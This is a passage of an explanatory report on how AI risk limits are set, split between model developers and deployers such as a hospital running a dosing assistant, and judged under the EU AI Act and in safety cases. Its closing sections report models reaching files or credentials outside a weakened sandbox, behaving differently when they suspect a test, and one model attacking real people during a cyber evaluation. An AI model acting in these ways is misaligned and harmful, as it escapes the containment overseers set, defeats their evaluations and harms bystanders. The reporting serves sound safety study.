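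Other omissions make the estimates too high. The nine cyber models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't improve their methods in response. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the AI's safeguards. Until analysts include such effects, the total loss across the nine scenarios could be too high or too low.

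The link from benchmarks to real success is especially weak. Neither benchmark in the cyber study tests persuasion, although the largest increase was in phishing. The simulated experts had to infer a model's ability to deceive people from its ability to solve technical puzzles. Controlled experiments would give more direct evidence for some crimes, but nobody can run a realistic trial of state espionage. The researchers hope to publish predictions before such experiments take place and compare them with the results.

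Experts can also make simple mistakes. In the cyber study, one human expert estimated that AI would reduce a parameter to a third of its baseline, apparently because they ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Experts simulated by language models are cheaper, but Jackson and colleagues warn in the workshop report that using language models to estimate the risk of language models is circular. A model might also bias its answers if it detected the purpose of the questions.

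### Adding up over many deployments

Analysts can add losses measured in the same unit, such as dollars, if they don't count any loss twice. For misuse, they should count attackers instead of deployments, because the criminals in the fraud example don't necessarily make ten times as many attempts when ten companies offer the same model. Accidents do increase with the number of services that use the model.

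Services failing together doesn't change the average total harm, but it makes a disaster more likely. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 1% chance a year of a serious fault in their dosing assistant. On average, one hospital a year has such a fault. If the faults are independent, the chance that ten or more hospitals have one in the same year is about 1 in 13 million. If the fault is in the model they all use, there is a 1% chance each year that all 100 have it.

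A deployer can't see this risk by examining only its own service, but the developer at least knows that the services share a model. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to consider both how small harms build up with mass use and how shared models spread the same error.

### Rough numbers or qualitative grades

Supporters of numerical estimates argue that numbers make mistakes easier to find. If a model predicts that AI will multiply losses by ten and losses hardly change, analysts have a reason to revise the model. A prediction that AI will increase losses "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues add that published figures let experts see exactly where they disagree. In the fraud example, one expert might accept the number of attempts but dispute the success rate.

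The main objection is that detailed calculations can make guesses look like measurements. Some workshop participants doubted that complex models are justified when the data are so poor. Analysts also can't check their estimates of catastrophes against past events, as they can for floods, because the catastrophes haven't happened.

Bands are a compromise. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of the UK's National Risk Register, which uses standard scores for likelihood and impact to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks. But bands don't remove the difficulty near a limit. With bands of $1 million to $10 million and $10 million to $100 million, added losses of $12.5 million and $20 million would fall in the same band, although only the larger one reaches the developer's tier.

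Rough numbers seem better than grades such as "moderate" if analysts publish the ranges and assumptions behind them. An assessor who assigns a grade has also guessed how likely and how severe the harm is, but nobody else can check the guess. How accurate the numbers must be depends on their purpose. Analysts using two different risk models may get different total losses but find that the same safeguard would reduce the loss most, which may be enough to decide what to build first.

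Deciding whether a risk is acceptable is more demanding, and the workshop report suggests it may require cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates. In the fraud example, the best guess of $12.5 million is below the tier, but the upper end of the range, $39 million, is far above it. The developer's criterion therefore has to specify in advance which figure to compare with the tier.

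## Dividing risk acceptance between developer and deployer

A limit on risk also needs an owner who is entitled to accept the remaining risk. No single organisation knows or controls all four quantities in the earlier formula for yearly risk.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe two traditions that rarely meet. Traditional safety engineers work "downstream", assessing a system where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads. Researchers on frontier AI work "upstream" and study the model apart from any application, asking for example whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. The injuries from a dosing assistant depend on work in both places:

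| Quantity | Who can measure it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests (N) | The deployer; the developer may see the traffic but not its purpose | The deployer; the developer can also cut off access |
| Chance of a wrong answer (p) | The developer under stated conditions, and the deployer on its own questions | Mostly the developer; the deployer can change the instructions, the reference material or the model it buys |
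| Chance that a wrong answer does harm (c) | The deployer | The deployer |
| Severity (S) | The deployer | The deployer, by excluding frail patients or dangerous medicines |

Being able to measure a quantity doesn't entitle an organisation to accept the risk. When a hospital uses the model, the person who gets hurt is a patient, who has no contract with the developer and may not know the model exists. The hospital, unlike the developer, owes that patient a duty of care. It also answers to a health regulator, so it has some standing to accept a small risk on the patient's behalf.

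### Splitting a limit of one injury a year

Take the health authority's earlier limit of one injury a year from the dosing assistant, which answers 36.5 million requests a year and injures someone with 1 in 100 of its unchecked errors. If m is the share of wrong answers that the pharmacist misses, the limit requires

36,500,000 × p × m × 1/100 ≤ 1, or p × m ≤ 1/365,000.

A pharmacist who catches 95% of wrong answers has an m of 0.05, so the model's error rate must be below about 5.5 in 100,000. The model in the earlier example made 10 errors in 100,000 answers, so a pharmacist using it would have to catch about 97.3% of its wrong answers.

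| Model's error rate | Share the pharmacist must catch at 100,000 requests a day | Share at 200,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 in 100,000 | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| 10 in 100,000 | 97.3% | 98.6% |
| 5.5 in 100,000 | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| 2 in 100,000 | 86.3% | 93.2% |

The developer can promise an error rate for a named version of the model, on a described set of questions, with stated settings. It would need about 55,000 correct answers in a row, under the zero-failure rule, to show a rate below 5.5 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. The hospital can promise to cap its requests and to keep the pharmacist's catch rate above a stated level. It could show a catch rate above 97.3% by planting about 110 wrong doses, if the pharmacist caught every one. Neither can promise a limit of one injury a year without relying on the other's figure. If each figure has 95% confidence, the confidence that both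 hold is only guaranteed to be at least 90%.

The developer's figure also cannot be assumed to hold for the hospital's assistant, because the hospital adds instructions, a dosing guide and filters that change what the model writes. Neumann and Singh's *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* describes a similar problem in a company's mental health chatbot. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a bought-in classifier labels the combined text a crisis, and a language model replies accordingly. The employee's passing remark ends up in a formal report, even though each component may have done what its supplier said it would. Neumann and Singh observe that each party can usually see and control only the components it manages, so the hospital would have to measure p again on the finished assistant.

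### Safety elements out of context

Car parts suppliers have a similar problem because a company that makes a microcontroller may not know whether it will be used in the brakes or the windows. ISO 26262 lets the supplier develop it as a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes what a future vehicle will require, for example that the chip must meet ASIL D, and builds the chip to match. It also writes down its assumptions of use, which are the conditions the carmaker must check before relying on the supplier's safety claims. For example, the supplier might assume that a separate watchdog circuit will restart the chip if it stops responding.

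The carmaker compares each of the supplier's assumptions with the actual vehicle. If the supplier assumed a watchdog and the vehicle has none, the carmaker can add one, ask the supplier to change the chip, or analyse whether the difference matters. The supplier makes a conditional claim about the chip but never accepts the risk of a crash. The carmaker, which has done the hazard analysis, decides whether the whole vehicle is safe enough.

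A model developer could write the same sort of document. It might state that the error rate for dosing questions is below 5.5 in 100,000 if the patients are adults, the questions are in English, the current dosing guide is in the prompt, and a qualified person checks every answer and catches at least 95% of errors. The hospital could check each condition and would find, for instance, that the claim didn't cover its neonatal ward.

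McDermid and colleagues discuss why elements out of context are hard to analyse, even in cars. The assumptions of use are harder to complete for a language model. A chip has a limited number of pins and a specification for each, whereas a dosing question can be asked in endless ways, and the developer may not know which differences between them matter. If the model confuses "mcg" with "mg" and nobody has noticed, the developer won't write an assumption of use about abbreviations.

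A carmaker can also rely on the chip staying the same after the check, but a developer can replace a model on its own servers overnight. Suppose the old version makes 5 errors in 100,000 answers and the pharmacist catches 95% of them, which gives about 0.9 injuries a year. An update removes many obvious errors and adds a few subtle ones. The new version makes 4 errors in 100,000 answers, but the pharmacist catches 90% of them, so injuries rise to about 1.5 a year. The hospital is now over its limit, even though the developer has kept its promise and lowered the model's error rate.

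The hospital therefore needs a model version that doesn't change, notice before the developer withdraws it, and time to test the replacement. It also needs to retest how often the pharmacist catches errors, because the old catch rate was measured on the old model's mistakes.

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* points out that companies integrating a closed language model can't trace it from data collection to testing, as safety engineers normally do with a machine-learning component. By contrast, a carmaker can ask a chip supplier for its failure analysis and have an independent assessor examine how the supplier worked. The paper's safety argument leaves companies that use a closed model to choose the model, evaluate it and put guardrails around it. The paper marks gaps even in these steps, because it is still unclear how a safety monitor for the model would work.

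### Software of unknown provenance

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, offers a precedent for cases where the device maker doesn't know how a supplier developed its software. It has rules for "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP), a term that covers generally available software that nobody developed for a medical device, such as an operating system, and older software without adequate development records. A language model bought from a supplier fits the first description well.

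The device maker takes responsibility for such software without having to inspect how its supplier built it. If a failure of the software could injure someone, the maker specifies what the software has to do and what hardware and other software it needs to run, and records the exact version. The maker also checks the supplier's published list of known faults, if there is one, for any that could lead to a hazard in the device. It plans how it will assess updates and what it will do when support ends.

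Under the standard, the maker determines how strict the development process must be by assuming that the software will fail, however low its failure rate, and counting only safeguards outside the software. These would include the hospital's pharmacist but not the developer's benchmark scores. This assumption can't be used to estimate residual risk, because if every answer were wrong, a pharmacist who caught 95% of the errors would still miss enough to injure about 18,000 people a year. The hospital would need the actual error rate to show that it met the limit of one injury.

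A list of known faults is useful for ordinary software because a fault usually has a description, a set of conditions that trigger it and eventually a repair. A developer could publish that its model sometimes misreads units, but the hospital still wouldn't know which questions to avoid. Recording the version is also hard if the developer keeps the same product name while changing the model, its hidden instructions or its filters. With agents, a device maker also can't list every component in advance because, as Neumann and Singh note, agents may look for and select outside tools while they work.

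The division of risk acceptance depends partly on how the developer releases the model. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, points out that access through an online interface and open-source release give the parties different degrees of control. A hospital that downloads the weights can keep the version it tested for as long as it likes, which solves the problem of remote updates. But the hospital also becomes responsible for finding faults, and the developer can no longer repair the hospital's copy.

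*What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) argues that general-purpose models can exceed the limits of assurance methods designed for a particular context. It fits existing research on the safety of general-purpose AI into the BIG argument ("balanced, integrated and grounded"), a pattern for safety cases that brings ethical and technical questions together. The paper focuses on the company that integrates a closed model and has to make the argument even though much of the evidence belongs to someone else.

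### The division in the EU's AI Act

EU law divides what earlier sections called the deployer into two roles, "provider" and "deployer". The provider of an AI system develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. The company that trained the underlying model has a third role, provider of a general-purpose AI model. A software firm that sells the dosing assistant is the system's provider, and the hospital that buys it is the deployer. A hospital that builds its own assistant has both roles.

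Much depends on a system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. Evidence of that purpose includes instructions, technical documents and sales material. A provider that forbids medical use in its terms but shows doctors using the product in its advertisements would struggle to argue that medical use falls outside the intended purpose.

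| Legal role | Main duties concerning risk | Must it judge the remaining risk acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Article 53: document the model and inform companies that build on it | No |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | Article 55: evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | For systemic risks, if it follows the Code of Practice |
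| Provider of a high-risk AI system | Article 9: manage risks in the intended use and in foreseeable misuse | Yes, for each hazard and overall |
| Deployer of a high-risk AI system | Article 26: follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor it | No |

Article 9 comes closest to setting a risk acceptance criterion. It requires the system's provider to define metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the intended purpose, and then to test against them. The Act gives no figure, so the firm selling the dosing assistant would choose the limit on errors, subject to any stricter medical rules. No article requires the model's developer to judge whether the ordinary accidents caused by its model are acceptable across all the products that use it.

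The Act's parts on high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them because the supporting standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws. Dosing software would probably fall in the later group, as a medical device that needs outside certification. For products in that group, the Commission may also limit Article 9 and the supply-chain rules where the product's own law protects people at least as well. It must specify these cases by August 2027.

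Standards could eventually supply some of the missing detail. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, European standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

### Who becomes the provider

Under Article 25, as summarised in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), a company takes on a provider's obligations if it rebrands a third party's system, modifies it substantially or puts it to a high-risk use. If a hospital turns a general chatbot into a certified dosing tool, the hospital replaces the chatbot's maker as the provider of that particular system, which is now high-risk.

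Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider must then give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing. This is similar to what a chip supplier puts in a safety manual. A separate paragraph of Article 25, which now explicitly names AI models, requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, access and help that the provider needs. The paragraph exempts free and open-source components unless they are general-purpose models. It is hard to see how a developer could negotiate such an agreement with everyone who downloads its weights, although a licence might contain standard terms.

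A company that retrains a model may also become the provider of a new model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens when the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Few deployers will come near that threshold. Suppose the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which makes the threshold 10²⁵. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token of text. If a hospital retrains a 100-billion-parameter model on 50 million tokens of its own records, it uses about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1/300,000 of the threshold. The rule spares small companies from duties meant for large laboratories. But even a little further training can undo a model's safeguards, so computing power is a poor measure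 of whether the developer's safety evidence still holds. The hospital could invalidate that evidence without becoming responsible for the model. It would remain responsible for the dosing system under Article 9, which covers the risk of injury to patients but not the risk that someone steals the retrained model and misuses it.

### Bans on high-risk uses

Developers also try to divide responsibility by contract. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, for example, barred customers from giving tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. As written, this resembles a restriction in an operational design domain.

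But the developer can't check the condition. It can see that a question concerns a dose but not whether a pharmacist will read the answer. "Appropriate involvement" doesn't specify a catch rate, and whether the limit of one injury a year is met depends on whether that rate is 95% or 97.3%. If the developer discovers a breach, it can close the account, but that might leave a ward without the assistant in the middle of a shift. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' model cards and system cards try to set out intended uses and limitations, but adoption is uneven and most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

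A developer's ban on using a model without human review may leave most of the harm in place even if most customers obey it. Suppose ten hospitals run identical assistants with an error rate of 10 in 100,000. Nine have a pharmacist who catches 95% of errors, and each of these hospitals has about 1.8 injuries a year. The tenth ignores the ban and has about 36, roughly two thirds of the total of 53. The developer's terms put that hospital in breach of contract but do not prevent its injuries.

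Safety standards treat that outcome differently from a reduction in risk. Ziosi and colleagues do not count risk transfer or risk acceptance as mitigation, because neither reduces harm by itself. By that test, a ban counts as a safeguard only to the extent that it lowers N or c, rather than just moving liability. It can do so if the developer detects and blocks forbidden uses, or if careful customers change their plans after reading the terms.

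Under EU law, the original provider of an AI system doesn't have to cooperate with a company that turns it into a high-risk system if the provider has "clearly specified" that nobody should do so. This is reasonable, since a vendor that never offered a medical product shouldn't have to support one. But the vendor only has to state the ban, not enforce it, so a hospital that went ahead anyway might not learn about failure modes that the vendor already knew of. The exemption covers AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, but doesn't release the developer of a general-purpose model from its duty under Article 53 to inform companies that integrate the model.

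Placing every duty on the deployer could also make the developer less careful. An article in Fast Company Middle East compares the developer to a food supplier that relaxes its quality control because it expects restaurants to inspect everything. In the dosing example, a developer that let the error rate rise from 5.5 to 10 in 100,000 would do less testing, but the hospital would have to raise its pharmacist's catch rate from 95% to 97.3% to stay within the same limit. Customers who can measure the error rate and switch to another model would discourage this, but many can't do either. Lloyd's Register Foundation (2026), a safety charity, likewise argues that an AI system must be created and operated safely as well as used safely.

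A developer could replace the ban with a conditional permission. It would allow dosing assistants for hospitals that show the results of planted-error tests, cap their requests and report injuries. In return, the developer would state an error rate and keep the model version fixed. This would turn the usage policy into assumptions of use that somebody checks. It would cost the developer money and make it harder to deny responsibility after an accident, which may be why a general prohibition is more attractive.

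### Risks that no deployer can accept for others

The hospital can identify the people exposed to its assistant, but when a criminal uses a model to attack a power company, the victims are not patients or customers of any deployer. A marketing agency that buys access to the same model has no standing to accept that risk and can reduce it only by protecting its own account. Responsibility for accepting the risk of deliberate misuse therefore stays with the developer, which controls what the model can do, who gets access and what the safeguards block. Article 55 likewise places the duties for systemic risk on the developer alone.

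A developer that underestimated the risk of a hosted model can add a filter, restrict access or shut the model down. It can't do this to copies of published weights, so its decision to release them covers every future user, including those who strip out the safeguards. A licence can bind a hospital, but it won't stop an anonymous attacker. The developer should therefore judge the risk of an open release as though its safeguards were absent, unless it has good evidence that they still work after further training.

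Ordinary accidents become a shared problem when many deployers use the same model. If 100 hospitals may each cause one serious injury a year, together they may cause 100, a total that no hospital has accepted. If the health authority instead set a national limit of 10 a year and divided it equally, each hospital could cause 0.1 injuries a year. With a pharmacist who catches 95% of the model's errors, the model's error rate would then have to be below about 0.55 in 100,000.

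Showing this would take about 550,000 correct answers in a row. At two minutes an answer, checking them would take pharmacists about 18,000 hours, which is too much for one hospital. But the hospitals use the same model, so they could split the checking and spend about 180 hours each, if they use the same version and instructions and ask similar questions. They can't pool the evidence on their pharmacists, because catch rates will differ between hospitals.

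A national limit on the average would still not account for the chance that every assistant fails at once. McDermid and colleagues suggest judging the strength of a model's guardrails by borrowing the idea of common-mode failures, in which one cause defeats several safeguards together. The same idea applies to hospitals that share a model. The developer or a regulator could count those hospitals and decide whether some should use another model or keep a manual procedure ready.

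### Company, regulator or public

Companies currently set most of the limits on severe risks. They know their models best, can act within hours, and would bear some of the cost of a disaster through lawsuits and lost business. But they earn the revenue from a release while most of the harm would fall on other people, and a large enough catastrophe would cause more damage than any company could pay for. It therefore makes sense to let companies propose limits but not make the final decision.

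Tolerable risk depends on society's values, which a company has no mandate to determine. This favours having regulators set the limit, as Koessler and colleagues argue. A regulator can compare AI with other hazards, apply the same limit to competitors, and answer to an elected government. But it would depend on developers for estimates of p and on deployers for almost all other information, and it may find that nobody has combined the two.

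The EU also divides supervision between the model and the systems built on it. The Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models. Under the 2026 amendment, its AI Office also supervises AI systems that the model's developer, or another company in the same group, builds on that model, with exceptions where a specialised national authority is already responsible. If a hospital or an independent firm builds a dosing assistant on a bought model, the AI Office supervises the model and national authorities supervise the assistant. McDermid and colleagues also discuss which regulator should deal with which risk. For the dosing assistant, the health authority is the natural choice to set the limit on injuries, since it already weighs such injuries against the benefits of treatment. It would need a right to see the developer's evidence to check whether the limit was met.

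The public could have a more direct say through parliament or a citizens' panel. Given honest estimates, people without technical training can judge whether faster treatment justifies 10 injuries a year, or whether a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe is too high. But they can't judge whether the estimates are right, and for catastrophes the experts disagree by factors of ten or more. A public vote on a risk limit would make the developer's guess seem more legitimate than it is if nobody can measure the risk.

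A national parliament can accept a risk for its own citizens, but when people everywhere can use or download a model, an attack with it may hit a country that had no part in the decision. HSE could set a limit for Canvey Island because ministers answered to its residents. No existing body answers to everyone exposed to the most severe risks of a general-purpose model. A national limit is still better than a company's own, and a developer would have to meet the strictest limit set by any country where it wants to operate.

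## Deciding whether the evidence meets the criterion

Someone has to compare a model's estimated risk with the risk limit and decide whether to release it. In the process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, this comparison comes near the end but uses criteria set in the planning stage at the start.

### Comparing the estimate with the limit

In the earlier fraud example, whether the model passes depends on which figure the developer uses. Its best guess of $12.5 million in added losses a year is below its $15 million tier, but the range extends to $39 million. The model would fail at the top of that range and also at the simulation's average of about $16 million, although the added loss has only a 46% chance of reaching the tier.

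A margin makes the test stricter by requiring the best guess to fall some distance below the tier. The EU Code requires a margin for each severe risk but lets the developer choose its size. Here the upper end of the range is about three times the best guess, so a developer that wants to be 95% sure of staying below the tier could require a best guess below about $5 million. Better data on the criminals' success rate would narrow the range and allow a smaller margin.

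In August 2026 Anthropic had to judge an estimate very close to its threshold for automated research, which is a doubling in the speed of AI progress. In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

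METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold. A margin of only 2% would have lowered the limit to 1.96 and put that indicator over it. In November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models rather than its observations of current ones.

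### Combining unlike risks

After comparing each risk with its limit, a developer still needs one verdict on the model. It can start by expressing each risk as a percentage of its limit. With a weighted sum, it averages these percentages, giving more weight to the risks it cares about most, and accepts the model if the average is below a chosen figure, such as 75%. Under "globally at least equivalent", which is related to the railway rule GAMAB, it accepts an increase in one risk if the others fall by at least as much. With a veto, it rejects the model if any risk exceeds its limit.

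The three rules can give different verdicts on the same model. In this invented example, all risks have equal weight:

| Model | Dosing accidents | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Weighted sum | Offsetting | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present model | 80% | 60% | 50% | | | |
| Model A | 40% | 30% | 110% | Accept (average 60%) | Accept (total falls from 190 to 180) | Reject |
| Model B | 80% | 70% | 60% | Accept (average 70%) | Reject (total rises to 210) | Accept |
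| Model C | 90% | 90% | 90% | Reject (average 90%) | Reject (total rises to 270) | Accept |

Model A passes the offsetting test because fewer dosing accidents and cyberattacks make up for a greater risk of biological attack, although the victims would be different people. The weighted sum also allows harm to some people to be offset by benefits to others, and its result depends on the weights. If biological weapons count three times as much as each of the other risks, Model A's average rises to 80% and the developer must reject it.

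A veto prevents such trades but doesn't account for how risks add up. Model C passes even though it comes close to every limit. The developer can also weaken a veto by dividing a risk into smaller ones. If it splits cyberattacks into attacks on companies and attacks on power grids, and gives each the old limit, the model could cause up to twice as much harm and still pass. More categories also mean more false alarms. If each of ten acceptable risks has an independent 5% chance of appearing to exceed its limit because of measurement error, the developer will wrongly reject the model about 40% of the time.

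Combining a veto on each risk with a cap on the total avoids the worst of these results. Of the three candidates, only Model B would pass both tests. The combination also fits EU law and the Code of Practice, which call for companies to judge risks both separately and overall. The cap still needs weights, but a model with a risk that is unacceptable by itself fails whatever the weights are.

### Recording the reasons in a safety case

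Safety engineers usually use a safety case to record why a risk is acceptable. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The hospital's main claim might be that its dosing assistant injures at most one patient a year on adult wards. The hospital would split this into claims about the error rate, the number of requests and the pharmacist's checks, then attach evidence to each. A reader who doubts the conclusion can look for a claim that fails.

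According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, developers of the most advanced models typically rely on three arguments: that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. *Safety Cases* (2024) rates sixteen narrower arguments on how soon developers could make them, how much confidence they could give, and how well they would apply to very powerful systems. No argument received full marks on all three, though monitoring was among the strongest.

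*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) offers a pattern for a whole safety case, intended for both general-purpose models and narrow systems. The argument is "balanced" because it covers other ethical issues, such as privacy and equity, alongside safety. It is "integrated" because it connects the social, ethical and technical evidence in a way others can trace. It is "grounded" in established safety practice, including attention to context and matching the effort to the risk.

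A developer can begin such a case before anyone has chosen a use, but it can't finish it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that assert safety directly from claims that hold only under specific constraints. For ordinary accidents, a developer without a defined use can make only the constrained sort:

| Claim | Can the developer support it at release? | What has to wait |
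|---|---|---|
| The model can't give a novice more than a stated amount of help with a known biological weapon | Yes, if testers have brought out its full ability | New checks as users build better tools around it |
| Filters on the hosted model stop 99% of dangerous requests | Yes, for the attacks that testers tried | The rate once attackers have adapted |
| The model makes fewer than 5.5 errors in 100,000 dosing answers | Yes, for a described set of questions and settings | A test on the hospital's own questions and instructions |
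| The dosing assistant injures at most one patient a year | No | The number of requests, the pharmacist's catch rate and the harm per error |
| No group of patients suffers an unfair share of the errors | No | Knowledge of who the patients are |

The last claim belongs to the "balanced" part of the BIG argument. A developer can compare error rates for male and female patients in a test, but whether the result is fair also depends on which patients a hospital treats and who checks their doses.

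A record of the reasons helps outsiders only if they can read it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a serious reason for secrecy, since the risk being assessed was the speed of AI progress. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but the public couldn't check the argument behind those conclusions.

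### Anthropic's rating of "low"

Anthropic's August report contains something close to a safety case for misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. The company makes eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that its list of threats is sufficient. It concludes from these claims that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings was low as of July 2026.

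That rating was worse than the one in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which called the risk from the models of summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic said in August that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Neither term has a number attached, so readers can't tell how much the risk rose or how close it is to being unacceptable.

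In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on behalf of METR. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

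These findings are consistent, and they show the same problem as the fraud example. The models would meet a criterion based on the most likely level of risk, but the same evidence would not be enough if the company had to rule out a high risk with confidence. The reviewers' main reason for agreement will also become weaker as models improve. A developer can, within limits, reuse evidence that its safeguards work, but a finding that one model is too weak to cause a catastrophe provides little evidence about its successor.

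In May, METR (2026) had criticized another part of Anthropic's previous report more harshly, concluding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

In November, Anthropic again rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low, this time for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security described the evidence in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Testers deliberately weakened a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the model from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. But the new model said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder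 to predict.

### When test results may not carry over to use

A test can miss abilities if the testers give the model poor instructions or too little time, or if the model deliberately underperforms. A test can also become too easy. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had become saturated, with models already scoring close to the maximum. Such a test shows that a model has reached a certain level of ability, but not how far it exceeds that level. A score of 98% leaves no room for a margin of ten percentage points, so the developer needs harder tasks or a different measure.

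A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so its test results may not show how it ordinarily behaves. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

Anthropic used a narrower measure, looking inside the model for signs that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

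Without that estimate, nobody can choose a suitable margin. Suppose a model breaks no rules in 1,000 tests. By the zero-failure rule, its failure rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, provided that it behaves in the same way outside the tests. A cautious assessor might count only the tests in which the model suspected nothing:

| Share of tests the assessor discards | Tests left | Failure rate that the rest can rule out |
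|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | Above 0.3% |
| 43% | 570 | Above 0.5% |
| 96% | 40 | Above 7.5% |

The margin would have to cover a factor of 25 in the last case and less than 2 in the middle one. Discarding every test in which the model considers that it might be being tested is probably too strict, because the model may still act as it otherwise would. It may also be too lenient, because the remaining tests are not a random sample and may be the ones with the least temptation to misbehave. A developer could learn more by running the same scenario with and without the clues that make it look like a test, and could publish the difference.

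Bad behaviour in a test deserves more weight than good behaviour. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

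A developer that can't trust a model's good behaviour in tests can rely more on safeguards that work whether or not the model behaves well. The hospital, for example, denies the dosing assistant permission to change patient records. For agents that need broad permissions, developers depend more on monitors that read the model's actions and reasoning. AISI warns that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, so developers may need to widen the margin for these safeguards too.

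### Releasing, holding and reopening

The decision usually comes with conditions. A developer can offer the model only through its own servers, limit some abilities to vetted customers, or delay release until a particular test or safeguard is ready. The safety case should state these conditions because the risk estimate assumes them. If the developer later publishes the weights of a model that it approved only for its own servers, the original decision no longer applies.

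Holding a model back from customers doesn't remove the risk from its use inside the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a fixed one-month period instead of waiting for a release. Regular assessments catch changes that happen without a release, such as a company giving its agents more access to its own computers.

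A serious incident, a large gain in ability, a new kind of deployer, or the failure of a safeguard should also reopen the decision immediately. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in a classifier, software that screens for dangerous content. It then revised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Regular tests of the safeguard could have revealed the gap sooner.

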